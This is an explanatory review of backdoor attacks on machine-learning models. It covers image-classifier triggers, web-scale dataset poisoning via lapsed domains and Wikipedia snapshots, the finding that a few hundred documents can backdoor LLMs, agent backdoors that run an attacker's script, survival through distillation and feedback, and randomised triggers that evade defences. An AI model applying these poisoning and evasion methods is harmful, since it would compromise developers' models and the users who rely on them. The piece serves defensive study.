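# Persistent backdoors in machine-learning models, and why randomised triggers evade defences

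## What is a backdoored model, and in what sense does the backdoor persist?

A backdoored machine-learning model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The attacker creates the backdoor by tampering with the training examples, the training procedure or the finished model. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan. The best-known early demonstration dates from 2017 and concerned image recognition. Work on defences has grown quickly since then. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine conferences. Many defences rely on the trigger looking the same every time, but an attacker can randomise its pattern and position for each input.

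### Classifiers and how they learn

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or stop sign. The photograph is represented as a row of numbers recording the brightness of each pixel. The classifier passes those numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The final layer produces a score for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

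The weights usually start out random. To train the model, the developer assembles a training set, which is a large collection of inputs, each with the correct label. A loss function measures the mismatch between the model's answers and those labels as a single number, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce that number. The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training.

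The training procedure doesn't distinguish true labels from planted ones. If every training picture with a white square in the corner has the label "truck", weights that encode this pattern lower the loss, just as they would for any other regularity in the data.

### Adding a trigger

For a trigger that covers part of an image, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give a formula that, in plain letters, reads:

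x' = t·k + x·(1−k)

Here x is the original image, t holds the trigger's pixels, and k is a mask, a grid the same size as the image with ones where the trigger goes and zeros everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the second term vanishes where k is 1, leaving the trigger's pixel, and the first term vanishes where k is 0, leaving the original pixel.

For example, a trigger could be a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top-left corner of a 32 by 32 greyscale image, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The mask has nine ones and 1,015 zeros. A pixel of brightness 0.3 inside the square becomes 1·1 + 0.3·0 = 1, and one outside the square stays at 0.3. A fixed trigger uses the same t and k for every image.

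Slight warps of the whole image and natural features such as a pair of glasses can also serve as triggers, though the formula does not cover them (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*).

A few more terms describe the attack and how well it works:

- The target label is the output the attacker wants a triggered input to receive, "truck" in the example above.
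- The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. If 500 examples out of 50,000 carry the trigger, the rate is 1%.
- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label.

Abbasi and colleagues' formula for the attack success rate covers the whole test set, including pictures that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate classifier with no backdoor would therefore score 10%, so only a rate well above that suggests a backdoor.

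In the simplest attack, the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images and changes their labels to the target. Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning because the new labels are visibly wrong, such as "truck" on an image of something else. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the images and leaves their correct labels in place. This generally takes more poisoned examples but is harder to spot by eye.

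### Why an accuracy test does not find it

Suppose a firm orders a ten-class image classifier from an outside supplier and will accept it if it is at least 90% accurate. (All the numbers here are invented.) The firm tests the delivered model on 10,000 photographs that the supplier has never had. The model labels 9,200 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%, so the firm accepts it. The model also has a backdoor triggered by a white square in one corner of the image, with an attack success rate of 100%.

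The 100% figure did not affect the test result because none of the 10,000 photographs had a white square in the corner. A larger test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor either, since the model would still get about 92% of them right. A model trained without the backdoor might have reached 92.4%, but that is only 40 more photographs in 10,000, and the firm has no such model for comparison. The gap is realistic, since Salem and colleagues measured 92.4% for a clean model and between 92% and 92.1% for their backdoored ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

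The firm could not realistically find the trigger by stamping random patterns on its photographs. A square of nine grey pixels with 256 brightness levels each allows about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns in a single position. A real model would probably also respond to patterns close to the trigger, which would make the search easier than this number suggests. Trigger inversion uses a finished model's own weights or outputs to guide the search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger.

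The attack in this example is called BadNets, after the paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). Later authors, including Salem and colleagues, tend to draw the trigger as the white square in the corner. The original experiments used one or several bright pixels at the bottom right of handwritten digits, and stickers about the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs.

A network without a backdoor misclassified 0.5% of clean digit images. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored versions, one for every way of mislabelling one digit as another, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the trigger was present, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label for at most 0.09% of images.

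The traffic signs were a harder case, since signs turn up at different sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers and wanted each to turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign:

| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
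| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

However, the averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3% in the bomb version. A user who knew how accurate a network without a backdoor is on each class would have had good reason to suspect a problem. So a backdoor can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and the attacker has to keep the reduction small enough to pass whatever check the user runs, which is not hard when that check is a single average.

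### Adversarial examples and malware

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Both attacks can have the same result, such as making a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But an adversarial example exploits an error that an honestly trained model already makes, so the attacker has to find an alteration that works. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first and has the model trained to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expect that fixing those bugs would leave backdoors in place, because neural networks are meant to pick out properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently.

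The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples in much the same way. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes both as integrity violations, meaning attacks that make a system produce the outputs an adversary wants. Evasion attacks use adversarial examples and take place once the model is in use. Backdoor poisoning has its own entry (NISTAML.023, with NISTAML.021 for the clean-label kind), which describes it as the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training data, to plant the behaviour, and test data, to present the trigger. A separate category, model poisoning, covers attackers who alter the model's parameters directly, which can also produce a backdoor.

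Malware in a model file is also a different problem from a backdoor. Some model file formats can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that loads such a file may run them. The malware does its damage through ordinary code, whatever the model predicts. A backdoor can consist entirely of weights, in a file that is safe to open, so even a flawless scan for malicious instructions would find nothing. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, has separate entries for "Embed Malware" and "Poison AI Model".

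The two entries also differ in how much evidence supports them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity grade for each technique, and the 2026 catalogue grades embedded malware "Realized" and poisoned models "Demonstrated". Training-data poisoning is also graded "Realized", but that entry covers every kind of poisoning, so its grade is not evidence that criminals are using backdoors in particular.

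### Two senses of persistence

In computer security, persistence means an intruder's ability to stay in a system after the first break-in. MITRE ATLAS applies the idea to AI as tactic AML.TA0006. It defines persistence as keeping access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions", and lists poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical of what an attacker leaves behind.

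A backdoored model counts as persistent because the backdoor can survive the usual response to a break-in. If the victim changes every password, patches the servers and restarts them, the servers load the same weights file as before and the trigger still works. Deleting the poisoned examples after training has finished is too late, since the behaviour may remain in the model, according to MITRE's entry on data poisoning. MITRE's catalogue therefore lists both training-data poisoning and model manipulation under persistence. It lists the later step of inserting the trigger into an input under attack staging.

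A backdoor in an image classifier lets the attacker decide one output, and only while the attacker can give the model an input containing the trigger. It does not let anyone log in or read files, so the word "foothold" can overstate the access it provides. Its usefulness to the attacker depends on what the victim uses the output for, and may be great if the output controls a face-recognition lock.

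A backdoor persists in the second sense if its trigger still changes the model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Users usually fine-tune the models they receive, which means training them further on their own examples, and this changes the weights that contain the backdoor. The backdoor can survive, at least in part. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary images and 61.6% of images with the trigger.

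A backdoor can remain available to an attacker for a long time without being able to survive retraining, and it can survive retraining without remaining available for long. If the victim never fine-tunes the model, even a backdoor that a single round of fine-tuning would erase stays in place. A backdoor that survives any amount of retraining is still lost when the victim replaces the model with a clean one from elsewhere. Abad and colleagues write that backdoors persist throughout a model's lifetime. That is fair for a model that nobody changes, but whether it holds for a model that keeps learning has to be tested by experiment.

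### Where a defender can look

There are three places to look for a backdoor, and each requires a different kind of access.

A defender's first option is to search the training data for examples that do not belong, either before or during training. This is the only one of the three options that can stop a backdoor from forming, but people who download a finished model usually can't use it, because they don't have the data it was trained on.

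A defender who has the finished model's weights can try to reconstruct a trigger, look for suspicious internal activity, or retrain the model in the hope of removing any backdoor. A backdoor may well leave detectable traces. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues identified groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

The remaining option is a run-time monitor, which examines each input and output while the model is in use and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Some monitors only need to send the model inputs and read its answers, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can use them. Monitors have to work quickly, and a high false positive rate, meaning many alerts on harmless inputs, would soon make one useless.

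Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed are applied after training and about a third during it, while few clean the data beforehand. They consider this emphasis on the late stage a weakness, because a defender at that point has to assume that the attack has already succeeded. Vassilev and colleagues note another limitation, that most of the countermeasures they survey target image classifiers whose backdoors have a fixed trigger pattern.

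## How does a backdoor reach the victim's model?

An attacker can add poisoned examples to the training data, train or alter the model that the victim receives, or use another model whose outputs the victim trains on. These routes require very different amounts of control, from posting web text that makes up a tiny part of what a developer collects to supplying the entire model.

### Poisoned training data

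Here the attacker only needs to change or add some training examples, and the victim trains the model. The dataset looks ordinary to the victim and is usually far too large for anyone to read.

Most early research assumed the attacker had this access and studied what they could do with it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get it. They examined ten image datasets that exist only as lists of web addresses with a caption or name for each picture. Users download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and whoever buys one can serve a different picture at the old address.

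At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed web domains and gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also described how to poison datasets built from Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

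They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of cases. This attack has no trigger and affects only one chosen picture, so the paper is strong evidence that outsiders can get data into a training set, but weaker evidence that they can plant a backdoor.

Maintainers can easily guard against swapped pictures by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The downloading software can then reject any file that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, but three newer datasets they looked at later had no hashes. A hash also doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it.

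### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Language models learn mostly from web text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In earlier studies of poisoned pretraining, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant much more of it, which suggested that these models would be safer.

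In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

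Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The researchers tested for this using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

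With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well even though the share fell more than twentyfold, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

The behaviour was very simple, though: the model had to write gibberish after one fixed phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this task partly because they could measure it without any further training. But they found the same dependence on the number of examples, rather than the percentage, for a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests.

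A more damaging behaviour seems to need many more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, language models that carry out actions such as running commands on a user's computer. Their backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned roughly half a million documents, 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, and kept every later training stage clean.

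In the largest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent read, it worked on 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous because a command that appears in 2% of independent attempts would appear at least once in 32 about 48% of the time, but it may still be the right measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

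Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. The rare-string backdoor then worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each and in a single training run. The 250-document result therefore applies to one simple behaviour and doesn't show how many documents other backdoors need. The victim would have had little evidence of the poisoning, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

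### Would the documents survive collection?

Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training set. A real attacker would have to post them somewhere and hope. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

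- 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments.
- The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to remove junk, text in other languages and low-quality writing.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to target about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider achievable with automated posting.

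The true number could well be higher, although the 0.13% treats every page with comments as open to the attacker and ignores the spam filters and moderators that would delete some of the posts. It does so because Graf and colleagues, to avoid harming real sites, replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting new ones. They also showed that the choice of channel matters a great deal. Text placed in automated advertising would fail, because the ad's content doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

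It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning when clean training follows it. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate of their file-path backdoor rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted claims favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Extrapolating from either result is risky because the two teams planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, and leading commercial models are far larger than any of these.

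### Outsourced training and downloaded models

An attacker who trains the model for the victim, or uploads a finished one, controls the examples, the labels, the training procedure and the weights, and so doesn't depend on crawlers and filters. The victim sees a working model with good test scores.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, write the attacker's training objective as a sum of two losses:

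L(T(x), y) + L(T(x+δ), t)

T is the model, x an ordinary input, y its correct label, δ the trigger and t the target label. Lowering the first term during training makes the model accurate on ordinary inputs, and lowering the second makes it give the target label when the trigger is present. The attacker therefore deliberately trains the model to get good test scores.

Model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face make backdoored models easy to distribute. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studied six backdoored language models, including one taken from Hugging Face, where its developers had posted it. With its trigger, this model gave harmful answers to 93.3% of harmful requests. Without the trigger, it still did so for 12.7%, against about 1% for the model it was built from, so a careful user might have become suspicious. The other five models had rates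 between 2.7% and 5.3% without a trigger, which are much easier to overlook.

Hashes help less here than they do with datasets. A matching hash confirms only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it can't detect a backdoor the publisher inserted.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report about the most advanced AI systems, treats data poisoning as the main threat and gives other routes lower priority. That ranking is reasonable for a company that trains its own models from scratch, but a small firm that downloads a model has more reason to worry about who made it.

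### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the answers of a larger one, the teacher. The aim is usually a model that runs cheaply or fits on a small device. For each input the teacher gives a probability for every label, perhaps 80% truck, 15% car and 5% for the rest. Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities T and the student's S, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

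D(T‖S) = Σ Tᵢ · log(Tᵢ / Sᵢ)

The sum runs over the labels, and the result is zero when the two models agree exactly. The attacker must control the teacher, but the victim trains the student, perhaps entirely on clean inputs.

Distilling with clean inputs offers real protection because a backdoored teacher behaves normally on them, so the student mostly copies normal behaviour. Hong and colleagues trained ten teachers with ten different backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and distilled each one into a student using 10,000 clean images of the same kind. The triggers worked at least 94% of the time on the teachers, but only 0% to 17.8% of the time on the students. Hong and colleagues describe this kind of distillation as not transferring backdoors, which is slightly too strong given that some students still responded to the triggers.

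The protection can disappear when the user has no suitable images, for instance because privacy law restricts access to them. Data-free distillation uses substitute images instead. One common method generates images on which the teacher and the student disagree as much as possible, because the student learns most from those. The two disagree strongly on an image with the trigger, since the backdoored teacher outputs the target label while the student still labels what the picture shows. The method can therefore generate something like the trigger by accident, and the student then learns to respond to it.

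Hong and colleagues tested three data-free methods. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten triggers worked on the student more than 90% of the time. One method used patches cut from a single unrelated picture. The patches were chosen without using the teacher, so its probabilities on trigger-free images must have been enough to pass on the backdoor.

Hong and colleagues also proposed a two-part defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD. The first part scrambles the order of the channels, which are groups of internal numbers, in the teacher's last few layers. This ruins the teacher's predictions on most ordinary images, but a backdoor often survives because it tends to rely on only a few channels. If the teacher's prediction for a generated image stays the same after scrambling, the defence treats the image as suspicious and reduces its influence. Late in training, the second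 part searches for a small change to the input that shifts the student's predictions on most images, then trains the student to ignore that change.

The table gives attack success rates for five of the ten triggers, with the student's clean accuracy in brackets. These results use the method that generates images by disagreement.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, data-free | Student, data-free with defence |
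|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 99.9% | 4.3% (74.6%) | 96.9% (71.9%) | 0.7% (68.3%) |
| Small 3 by 3 square | 98.7% | 1.7% (72.9%) | 96.8% (80.9%) | 33.3% (71.7%) |
| Watermark | 100% | 11.1% (77.5%) | 93.9% (82.7%) | 22.5% (78.2%) |
| Plain square in a corner | 97.8% | 9.1% (76.2%) | 37.8% (80.8%) | 1.9% (77.9%) |
| Faint change across the image | 100% | 1.2% (77.2%) | 0.3% (82.0%) | 1.9% (70.7%) |

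The defence removes most of the inherited backdoor, but not always all of it, and lowers clean accuracy. Accuracy fell most with the patches from a single picture, from 82.3% to 62.3%, while the watermark's success rate fell from 100% to 21.8%. Whether a backdoor transfers also depends on the teacher. The corner grid's success rate in the student was only 4.6% when the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16.

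All ten triggers were fixed, so these results don't show how well a randomised trigger would transfer. Accidental rediscovery might be less likely with no single pattern to find, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

Language models behave in a similar way. De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored models into student models using a popular public instruction dataset, and none of the students gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of triggered requests. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of the instructions, so the students had almost nothing to learn the backdoor from.

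De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor to survive distillation, using trigger words that are common in the kind of data a user was likely to choose. It reached about 60% in students, against roughly 10% for students of a clean teacher in most of the tests. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for image classifiers that lies dormant in the teacher and becomes active only in the student, even when the distillation data is clean, so testing the teacher would not be enough. The failure of ordinary backdoors to transfer is therefore reassuring mainly about attackers who did not plan for distillation.

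### Automatic labels, logged outputs and user feedback

Many developers have a model label their training examples because human labelling is slow and expensive. An attacker can exploit this to plant a backdoor even when the developer has good reason to trust the labelling model. In the experiments of *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a clean teacher model labelled the images used to train a student model, and the attacker controlled only some of those images. The attacker added the trigger to them and altered them so that the teacher gave them the target label. The student learned to associate the trigger with that label, which gave it a backdoor that the teacher did not have. The attack worked with 10% of the images poisoned, which is a large share for an outsider to control.

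Developers also train language models on text written by earlier models, including their own. To measure how much poison such text contains, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, asked poisoned models ordinary questions. They found poisoned content in less than 0.1% of the answers, again because ordinary questions rarely touch the trigger. In the question sets they examined, at most 0.24% of the questions related to the poisoned topics, and raising the original poisoning rate would not change that share.

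This reasoning assumes the attacker cannot influence the questions. If a company retrains its model on logged conversations with the public, an attacker can send the trigger many times as an ordinary user. Liang and colleagues also designed an attack that makes poisoned content appear in answers to unrelated questions, and models trained on those answers became about as compromised as the original. However, this content also appears in ordinary use, where someone may notice it.

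User feedback gives an outsider a more direct way to influence the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered a user who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it comes up. The votes look like normal feedback to the company, but if it later trains on them, the model can start repeating the false statement in other conversations.

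To establish an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues put 200 poisoned examples directly into a training set of 2,000. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. An ordinary user doesn't have that access, so these numbers don't measure what votes alone can do. However, they report that prompts and votes were also enough to implant invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. None of these changes needs a trigger, so they are not backdoors. Triggered backdoors from poisoned feedback do exist in research, including one in a model that De Muri and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face, but that model's makers had poisoned the feedback data themselves.

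### What has happened outside laboratories

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks through lapsed domains by searching two datasets for domains whose owners and pictures had changed since the dataset's release. They found one in the first dataset, which its new owner was using to show advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The search covered only this method of attack and is several years old. For tampered models, MITRE's catalogue gives only the grade "Demonstrated", as described earlier.

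Banerjee and Aarne present one case as a real attack. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. The case is plausible because a simple backdoor needs few documents, but confirming that the planted text caused the behaviour would require comparing the model with a version trained without it.

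## What is a randomised trigger, and what does it cost the attacker?

Nearly all the triggers described so far have one pattern, usually in one position. A randomised trigger has a new pattern and a new position for every input. Salem and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2020, in a paper that appeared at a conference in 2022, and called the result a dynamic backdoor. The attacker settles two things in advance: a set T of possible patterns, with a rule for drawing from it, and a set K of permitted positions. The trained model M should then satisfy:

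M(A(x, t, k)) = ℓ, for every image x, every pattern t in T and every position k in K

A is the stamping formula given earlier, and ℓ is the target label. A fixed trigger is the special case in which T and K have one member each. In the simplest randomised version, the attacker draws each pixel of the patch independently, with every brightness from black to white equally likely, so the patch looks like television static. The attacker stamps a separately drawn patch on each poisoned training image, in a position drawn from K, and labels the image ℓ. To use the backdoor later, the attacker draws another patch and stamps it on the input.

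### How many patterns are there?

A 5-by-5-pixel greyscale patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel allows 256²⁵ patterns, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A list of known triggers, like the lists antivirus programs use to recognise known malware, would therefore be useless. A computer that had recorded a trillion patches per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the possible patterns.

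Varying the trigger's position adds much less variety. A 5 by 5 patch can go in 28 × 28 = 784 places in a 32 by 32 image, and Salem and colleagues used only four in their main tests.

The variety of triggers matters most when a defender catches a triggered input. Salem and colleagues point out that a defender can cut a fixed trigger out of the image, stamp it on clean images and fine-tune the model to ignore it. If the trigger is randomised, the defender recovers only one of 10⁶⁰ possible patches, and the attacker never has to use that patch again.

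### Other triggers that vary

The patches can also come from a generator, a small neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a pattern. Salem and colleagues trained the generator together with the classifier, so that it learned to produce patches that work well as triggers. This training doesn't force the patches to differ, and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they looked almost identical until the researchers added more randomness to the generator.

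A conditional generator also takes a target label as input and makes a patch for that label. This helps an attacker who wants to choose any label when using the backdoor. With the other two methods, the position of the patch has to indicate the label, so Salem and colleagues gave each label its own region of the image and let its patch move only up and down within that region.

None of these patches depends on the picture underneath, so a patch that works on one photograph should work on the next. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, built input-specific triggers to avoid this. Their generator takes an image and returns a pattern for it. Different images must get clearly different patterns, and a pattern made for one image must not work on another. To enforce the second requirement, they trained the classifier on some images that carried another image's pattern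 but kept their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the target label to 99.3% of images that carried their own pattern. It gave the correct label to 88.2% of images that carried another image's pattern, compared with 94.7% of images with no pattern. Patterns from other images still caused some errors, though far fewer than a reusable trigger would.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used a network that hides a short piece of text in an image as faint noise. The text is the same for all images with a given target label, but the noise depends on the image. Their definition requires only that different images have different triggers, so one image's trigger could still work on another.

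The best-known image-warping trigger is fixed, even though the pixel changes it makes depend on the picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts the pixels of a picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The attacker uses one map of shifts for every image and trains the classifier to ignore other warps. On CIFAR-10, the chosen warp produced the target label 99.6% of the time, while with randomly altered warps the classifier gave the correct label for 93.6% of images. With a randomised trigger, every random draw is supposed to work.

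### How well do randomised triggers work?

Salem and colleagues tested random patches, the generator and the conditional generator on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They sorted CelebA's celebrity photographs into eight classes by make-up, smile and whether the mouth was slightly open. They tried backdoors with a single target label and backdoors that let the attacker choose any label. The attack success rate was at or very close to 100% in every test.

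The backdoors lowered clean accuracy little, if at all. The CIFAR-10 figures given earlier, about 92% against 92.4% for a clean model, come from the backdoors in which every label was a possible target. The largest loss on that dataset, under two percentage points, came from random patches with a single target label. On MNIST, accuracy was 98% or 99%, against 99% for the clean model. On CelebA, the backdoored models matched the clean model's 70% or exceeded it by about two points. Salem and colleagues attributed this to the random and generated patches guarding against overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise its training examples.

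A buyer who checked average accuracy would have accepted all of these models, and several detection tools also missed them. However, the images were no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and there were never more than ten classes.

Salem and colleagues also tested square patches from one to six pixels wide, using the conditional generator on MNIST. The smallest patches worked poorly as triggers and lowered clean accuracy, while a 5 by 5 patch gave 100% attack success and 99% clean accuracy.

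### Why can a network learn a trigger that keeps changing?

The patches in the test were almost certainly new to the model, so it can't have memorised them. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to respond to a broad class of patches that don't occur in ordinary pictures.

Patches of static differ from one another, but nearly all of them have large jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. On average, two neighbours differ by a third of the brightness range, or about 85 levels out of 256. A 5 by 5 patch has 40 pairs of neighbours, and averaging over them evens out most of the chance variation, so in roughly 95% of patches the average difference is between about 60 and 110 levels. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky or a car door usually differ by far less. A network could therefore recognise nearly all of the 10⁶⁰ patterns with one simple rule, by detecting a small area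 with large jumps in brightness.

Salem and colleagues used Grad-CAM to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that contributed most to the model's output. The maps highlighted the main object in clean images and, with all three methods, mostly the patch in triggered images. This fits the explanation, but Salem and colleagues didn't establish which property their models had learned. A saliency map shows only which area mattered, not what the network detected there.

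Fixed triggers provide more direct evidence. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on a single 3 by 3 pattern and then searched repeatedly for patterns that activated the backdoor. They found a continuous range, and many of the patterns worked better than the original. For instance, a model trained on a checkerboard also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped. If a network generalises this far from one trigger, it is less surprising that it can respond to a huge set of triggers after training on thousands.

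A model trained on one trigger may not respond to every variation of it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained a model with a small square of black and mid-grey pixels as the trigger, then varied the grey. Making it lighter had no effect on attack success, but making it darker reduced success sharply. An attacker who wants varied patterns to work reliably therefore has to include the variation in training.

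### What happens when the trigger moves?

A small change in the trigger's position can make the attack much less reliable. In the same experiments, Li and colleagues moved their 3 by 3 square by two or three pixels on a 32 by 32 image. The attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%, even though they had poisoned 25% of the training data. Flipping a triggered image from left to right reduced the success rate to about 1%.

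They then trained models on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped, shrunk and shifted, and the square's success rate stayed at 100% after the same changes. With ordinary training, the saliency map of a flipped or shifted image highlighted the object, as if there were no trigger, but after training on varied positions it still highlighted the trigger.

Salem and colleagues' randomised triggers tolerated flips and small shifts fairly well without being trained for them. In their tests, also on CIFAR-10, flipping the triggered images left the attack success rate at 93.4% for random patches with one target label and 88.6% for the conditional generator with all ten. With random shifts of up to four pixels, the rates were 89.2% and 73.2%. The flip result may slightly overstate the method's robustness, because a flipped patch could land on or near another permitted position.

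Salem and colleagues increased the number of trigger positions from four to eight and then to 16, and the conditional generator worked as well as before on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. But when they allowed every position in the image, attack success and clean accuracy both dropped significantly. For a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, 16 positions would be 2% of the 784 available.

A backdoor can work wherever its trigger appears in an image. Qiao and colleagues stamped their 3 by 3 patterns at random places, poisoned just 1% of the training images and got an average success rate of 98.7% across 51 patterns. Each of their models had one pattern and one target label. In Salem and colleagues' failed test, the classifier had to recognise a varied family of patches for every label and tell the families apart wherever they appeared. That combination may explain the failure, but Salem and colleagues did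 not repeat the test with a single target label, and the two teams used different networks.

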